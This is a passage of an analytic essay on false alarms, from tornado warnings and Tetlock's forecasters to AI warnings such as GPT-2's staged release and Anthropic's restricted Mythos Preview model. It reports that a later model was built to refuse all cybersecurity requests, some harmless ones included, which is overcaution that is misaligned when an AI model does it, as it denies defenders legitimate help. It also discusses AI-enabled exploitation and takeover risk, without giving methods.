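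A simple count of false alarms leaves out whether the warning and the response were reasonable, as the swine flu case shows. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. The government started a vaccination programme but suspended it after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive, but they doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction given what experts knew at the time. The warning may have fairly described a small chance of an epidemic, but the response is easier to criticise. One official adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have made the false alarm much less harmful. Others feared that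 the vaccine would then reach people too late.

### Do people stop listening?

The models of lost trust described earlier assume that false alarms make people less responsive. Tornado warnings are the best test of this. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, and about three-quarters of its warnings are false.

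*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. The effect held whichever areas and periods were used to calculate the ratio. It was about as large as the effect of longer advance notice, so Simmons and Sutter saw no way to save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for catching more tornadoes.

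Deaths and injuries are the outcome that matters most, and measuring them doesn't depend on people's memories. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when warnings came. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone in places where a tornado or a tornado warning had occurred, usually within the previous month. Fewer people had done anything to protect themselves in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio. Based on the published coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher is associated with about 18% lower odds of acting, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

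People's impression of how common false alarms were had no significant effect on what they did, and it was almost unrelated to the actual ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. People were asked how *frequent* false alarms were, which may partly explain these results. In a county that gets one warning a year, false alarms are infrequent even if every warning is false. People could also learn to take a siren less seriously without being able to estimate how often it is false.

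Differences in how severe the events were could also explain the result. The 804 people came from only 17 places, so the study compares at most 17 false alarm ratios. Some of those places had just had a violent tornado, while Tulsa and Denver had had none. The model did not adjust for severity, and each county's ratio included warnings from the year of the event. A county where nothing happened would therefore tend to have both a higher ratio and residents with less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

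*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. When a warning turned out to be false, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than before.

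Based on the standard errors that Lim and colleagues published, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher could plausibly lower the odds of acting by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 15%. That range excludes the 18% fall in Trainor's data, although both studies probably overstate their precision because neighbours share the same county ratio.

Several differences between the studies could explain why their results conflict. In the southeastern counties, the average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the past five years had been false. Residents may notice the difference between 50% and 80% but not between 80% and 100%. Lim and colleagues also relied on people's memories of tornadoes that might have happened long ago.

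The meaning of a false alarm also changed. Until October 2007 the Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, so in the years that Simmons and Sutter studied, a warning could count as correct even if most of the people who heard it saw no tornado. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county warnings between 1996 and 2004, often at a safe distance from the storm. The new warnings, drawn around the storm itself, were expected to cover 70–75% less area.

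The most likely reason for the conflict, though, is that false alarms make people hesitate. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, the evacuation siren has gone off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait "to figure out whether it was real or not". In Lim's surveys, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Someone who spends five minutes checking before running to the basement will still report in a survey that they took shelter, but the delay could kill them if a tornado is on the way. This would explain why the effect appears in casualty figures but not reliably in surveys, though nobody seems to have tested it by timing people's responses.

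Newer studies of other hazards lean towards a weak effect of false alarms. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* used a survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, Japan, after a tropical storm in 2023. People who had thought before the storm that false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to take precautions than similar people who had not. A sample this small could miss a modest effect. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026) examined how people responded to earthquake alerts on their phones. Alerts raised trust if they arrived before the shaking and lowered it if they arrived during or after. The accuracy of the alert made no difference. People seem to judge a warning largely by whether it was useful to them.

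Explaining a false alarm may also limit the damage. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a University College London briefing note, Mackie reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. She adds that a properly constructed warning isn't refuted when nothing happens, just as fire insurance isn't shown to be a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. She is right that the precaution can still have been sensible, but the comparison goes too far if it means that we learn nothing when the disaster doesn't come.

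None of these studies tests whether people should respond less. If 60% of a county's warnings are false, a warning there means a 40% chance of a tornado in the area. In a county where 90% are false, the chance is 10%, so people there are right to feel somewhat less urgency. They make a mistake only if they ignore warnings that are still worth the small trouble of going to the basement.

### "Right, but early"

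Forecasters also have to decide how much a failed warning should change their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

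He then compared how much experts changed their beliefs after a failed forecast with how much Bayes' rule required. Many defended their original belief instead. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of their defences as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". For instance, an expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power could say that the coup of August 1991 had nearly saved it.

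An earlier article, *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998), found that experts applied the idea of a near miss selectively. They rejected claims that history had almost taken a course that would undermine their theory, but accepted such claims when a near miss would rescue it. Both habits were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

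These defences are sometimes true. A forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten, and some of those misses will be close. But an expert with a mistaken theory can offer the same excuses, so listeners need to check them against what the expert said beforehand.

A range of dates is the most useful record for judging a claim of "right, but early". A warner who said "within twenty years" has not been wrong after ten quiet ones, though each quiet year should have lowered trust somewhat. If another warner said "within ten years" and now asks for ten more, the listener has to judge how likely a real danger was to miss the first deadline. If that chance was one in four, credence in the danger falls from 50% to 20%. If the second deadline also passes, on the same assumption, it falls to about 6%. A warner can therefore reasonably claim to have been early once, with a considerable loss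 of trust, but has little credibility left for a second such claim.

A warner can also recover trust before any disaster happens, if the danger has to develop through known causal steps. Suppose the warner had named a step that was 80% likely to have occurred by now if the danger is real, but only 20% likely if it is not. If the step has occurred, it multiplies the odds that the danger is real by four, which exactly cancels the effect of the first missed deadline. The ozone warning gained support this way. In the case of Y2K, there were few serious computer failures during 1999, which counted against the worst predictions.

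The step must be one that sceptics did not expect. An increase in air travel does not support a prediction of a terrible pandemic, because everyone expected air travel to grow anyway. The warner must also name the step in advance, since almost any event can look like a step towards disaster afterwards. If the warner names no steps and will not give a date by which they would admit to being wrong, calling the warning "early" makes the claim impossible to test.

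"It nearly happened" is a fair defence of a failed warning when the evidence for the near miss comes from someone other than the warner. If a funnel cloud doesn't reach the ground, the tornado warning counts as false in the official statistics, even though the cloud shows that the forecaster had seen a real danger. Many people already make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% described one that had no good reason behind it. Following Tetlock, one should also ask whether the warner counts predictions that nearly failed, such as one that came true only by luck.

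### From tornadoes to unprecedented disasters

A tornado warning is for a specific place and time, so anyone can find out by the evening whether a tornado came. Counties in Lim's surveys had received an average of about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, and forecasters can calculate a false alarm ratio from thousands of warnings. People who warn of an unprecedented disaster may issue only a few warnings in a lifetime, often without a date.

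Acting on a warning about a new technology may also mean giving up its benefits for years, whereas going to the basement takes a few minutes. People who forgive a wasted quarter of an hour may not forgive that, so the relief and gratitude in Lim's surveys are poor evidence of how the public would react. Tetlock's findings probably transfer better, because experts can make the same excuses whatever they have failed to predict. But his experts were forecasting elections and economic growth, where they had plenty of past cases to learn from.

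The false alarm ratio also stops being useful for a disaster that has never happened. Every warning whose date has passed was followed by nothing, so the ratio is 100% for careful and careless warners alike. A tornado forecaster with that ratio over twenty years would be a bad forecaster, but here we can tell the careful warners from the careless ones only by their other predictions.

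## Warnings about AI from GPT-2 to Mythos

People who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI warned of something much smaller than the catastrophe implied by the usual story, in which it called the model too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened.

### GPT-2 and the missing fake news

GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways to misuse it: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. The post did not mention catastrophe or give a probability for any of these misuses. OpenAI held the model back, hoping to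 give people more time to discuss the implications, but admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and knew that other researchers could reproduce the model.

OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, which let it look for misuse at each size before publishing the next.

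The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, with no rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model before academics could. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, but no company can fix the public's tendency to believe fake news. EFF was right that outsiders could not check the warning, though its fear that OpenAI had no plan for a final release proved mistaken within nine months.

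Other people soon built their own versions, several of which Shevlane describes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with those involved. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours and roughly $43,000 worth of free Google computing on a copy, which he announced in June 2019 and planned to publish. It was much weaker than he had thought, and in an *Addendum* to his announcement he admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in testing it. In August two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's. One of them told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose output was easier to control.

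The warning itself encouraged some people to reproduce GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. OpenAI had shown that, and had also made the work seem dangerous. Leahy told Shevlane that "it was much cooler to do something scary".

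These copies let us see what happened with little precaution in place. From 22 August anybody could download a model close to the one OpenAI was withholding, so the precaution did very little for the last eleven weeks of the staged release. Shevlane estimates that it had delayed a malicious user by four to seven months. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat, and spammers rarely publish their methods, so eleven weeks without strong evidence of misuse prove little by themselves. But there was still no known wave of fake news written by GPT-2 after November, when nobody was holding the model back, so the staged release did not avert a disaster.

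OpenAI was right about what the model could do, though. According to its six-month follow-up, Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of people they surveyed judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but hardly anyone seems to have done so.

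Misuse did come later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models to write posts and comments, although none had gained much of an audience by doing so. The 2019 announcement was therefore close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but a premature warning about language models in general. "Early" is a fair defense of the general warning, because OpenAI had named the types of misuse in advance and said in November 2019 that they would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. But even the later harm has been modest compared with the 2019 headlines.

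Another defence of the staged release doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment and a possible case study in its original announcement, so it did not invent this defence afterwards. A similar argument persuaded Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that releasing it would do little direct harm but would weaken a useful habit of caution. Practising caution in this way still has a downside if the public mistakes it for a response to an emergency. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute adopted a staged release for a similar model, praised the intention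 but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

### Mythos and the software flaws

Seven years later, Anthropic, whose founders include several of the people who announced GPT-2, made a similar decision about a far more capable model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It said that other developers would soon have similar models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic therefore gave access only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

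This warning came with much better evidence than the one about GPT-2. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers have fixed both. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn such flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute also found the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The independent developer Willison (2026) supported restricting access in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds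 necessary to me*.

In that time, defenders found far more flaws than they could fix. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* report (2026), of 22 May, said the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was in a worse position. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of all severities had been fixed.

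On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It warned that if they released these models without safeguards, cyberattacks could become much more frequent and less predictable.

On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, seized on the release because it came only two months after the original warning. The timing does look bad, since Anthropic had said on 22 May that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the release also came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

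But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked the new model, Fable 5, from cybersecurity tasks and would pass such requests to a weaker model. This partly explains the dates. In early June the company had said that the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers but precise enough not to hinder defenders. Anthropic largely gave up on precision with Fable 5, and one of its managers admitted to Nolan that the model might block some harmless requests. Vetted partners got a version with fewer restrictions. The release therefore doesn't show that the April warning was false, because Anthropic held back the ability it had warned about.

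In July, after the release of Kimi K3, an open model that people can download and run themselves, the AI hardware company tiny corp accused Anthropic of being the "boy who cried wolf". An open model could be a good test of Anthropic's warning, since nobody can withdraw it or force its users to keep the safeguards. But Kimi K3 tests the warning only if it can build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, and only once attackers have had time to use it, so a few quiet weeks in summer could not settle the matter.

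On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

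It is hard to call the Mythos warning a false alarm, because the ability was real and attacks have become more frequent, as Anthropic said they could. But the Centre has not yet seen the new kinds of attack that would confirm the more frightening part of the warning. At present, Anthropic seems to have described a real danger whose size is still unknown. Its forecast about rival companies runs until June 2027, so it is too soon to call the forecast premature.

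Project Glasswing may also have averted some of the harm, but nobody yet knows how many attacks failed because a partner had already fixed the flaw, or how much of the autumn's rise would have happened with older models. Only about 6% of the reported open-source flaws had been fixed by late May, so the project cannot have given open-source software much protection at first. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of successful attacks on software that Mythos Preview had checked with those on similar software that it had not.

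### Do companies gain from frightening people?

Many critics think that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to advertise them. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", or self-promotion disguised as self-criticism. Jones writes that it is hard to know whether a newly announced catastrophe is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Jones also suspects that some companies call for regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs.

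Some of Jones's evidence is beside the point. Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars show that technology executives are poor forecasters, but those were boasts about good things. Jones also complains about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years or so. That estimate may be badly wrong, but it can't have been proven wrong within weeks. Jones does accept that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argues that hype makes people take those risks less seriously.

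The commercial motive is still a good reason to discount an unsupported claim of danger. Shevlane explains that a powerful new ability brings a laboratory both credit and risk, so other researchers hear any claim about the risk as a claim for the credit. Many of them took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 that way. A company that wanted attention would announce that its model was dangerous, just as a company with a dangerous model would, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of danger.

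What a company gives up is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, committed up to $100 million in free use of it, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. This would be an expensive way to advertise, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. But the restriction lasted only two months before a limited version went on sale at twice the price of the company's next best model, and many of the organisations with free access were potential customers. Anthropic could easily have acted out of both caution and commercial interest.

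Whether anyone else can check the claim matters more than Anthropic's motive for making it. Mozilla's engineers had to fix the flaws in Firefox whatever Anthropic's reasons for finding them, and the AI Security Institute ran its own tests. The motive should matter most when outsiders have to take the company's word, for instance on whether its safeguards are good enough to allow a release. In June, Anthropic had a strong financial interest in deciding that they were good enough.

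### Looking for failed predictions

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are two well-known cases, but critics usually accuse the whole AI safety movement of crying wolf. In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Soon afterwards, a writer sympathetic to the advocates tested the charge by asking on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false.

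Nobody sent an example that met this standard. People often mentioned GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back over much milder kinds of misuse. They also mentioned AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but in 2023 he predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail until 2043. Others cited calls for regulation, but the writer replied that wanting a precaution is different from predicting disaster without it.

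The writer conceded that some proposed limits had been too low. In 2023 a policy organisation called The Future Society put models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a class that it thought might pose an existential risk. Meta had already released a downloadable model above that level, and it had done no such harm. A reader who took the threshold seriously would have been alarmed by a harmless model, though the threshold wasn't quite a failed prediction.

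This was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the argument. The standard also excluded warnings too vague to be proven wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects it to happen. The writer said this refusal was either to his credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on the reader's point of view.

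The writer also checked the common claim that people have feared the end of the world with every new technology, "from trains to electricity", and found no credible expert who had thought that either would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. Many leading AI researchers, however, take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. This difference answers the usual form of the analogy, but it doesn't show that the AI researchers are right, because a small group of experts can share a mistaken theory.

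The writer replied that the Y2K danger was real and that programmers had fixed it. This is only partly right, since the worst fears about embedded chips were a false alarm. The writer also pointed out that programmers had known how to fix Y2K, whereas nobody has an agreed way to control AI that is much more capable than people, and this is the important difference.

The writer ended the audit by accepting that it will be fair to say their own movement cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years, or by about 2035. This commitment is commendably clear, but only one person made it, and most people who warn about AI have not agreed to it. If such AI does appear by then, that will show only that the movement was right about the technology.

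In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people concerned about AI were relying too heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk, given his forecasting record. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a single project to make a sudden leap using relatively little computing power. The leading systems have instead come from large companies that use enormous amounts of computing power.

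Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been about 20 when he made the earliest forecast and had since disowned it. They added that Garfinkel had selected mostly failures, as Garfinkel acknowledged, and had left out that Yudkowsky took AI seriously long before most people did. Some thought Yudkowsky had come closer to the truth than Hanson. Others said people should judge his arguments rather than defer to anyone.

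Yudkowsky's youth is a good excuse for the nanotechnology forecast but not for the 2008 debate, when he was nearly 30. Besides, Garfinkel was criticizing deference to Yudkowsky. What Yudkowsky expected in 1999 matters little to someone who has examined his arguments and found them convincing. But anyone who has simply adopted his probability has good reason to lower it, because his early forecasts were also confident predictions of sudden and drastic change.

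### Right about the technology, right about the danger?

Yudkowsky at first expected too much from AI too soon, but more recently many forecasters have underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the risks to humanity over the coming century. They also answered shorter-term questions, which the institute scored in 2025. One was whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The typical superforecaster expected it to happen in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

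By the odds rule, that result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or nearly four. It also counts against anyone who dismissed warnings about AI on the grounds that the technology was decades away. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was also higher, at 3% compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. But the medal does not necessarily support the higher figure.

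Rapid progress in AI only partly supports a forecast of harm, because such a forecast combines at least two claims. One is that AI will become very powerful by some date, and the other is that it will do great harm if it does. Suppose a sceptic puts the first at 40% and the second at 2%, which makes the overall risk 0.8%. Rapid progress might persuade the sceptic to raise the first figure to 80%, which would double the overall risk to 1.6%. Even certainty that such AI is coming would raise it only to 2%, far below the estimate of someone who thinks powerful AI would probably be fatal.

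Faster progress could also raise the second figure by leaving less time to make the systems safe, but that is a separate argument, and a mathematics medal is not evidence for it. The relevant evidence for the second figure is how AI systems behave when people try to control them, what people do with them, and whether defences keep up. GPT-2 could write convincing propaganda, but almost nobody used it for that. The attacks since September are more worrying evidence because they show people using an AI ability to cause harm.
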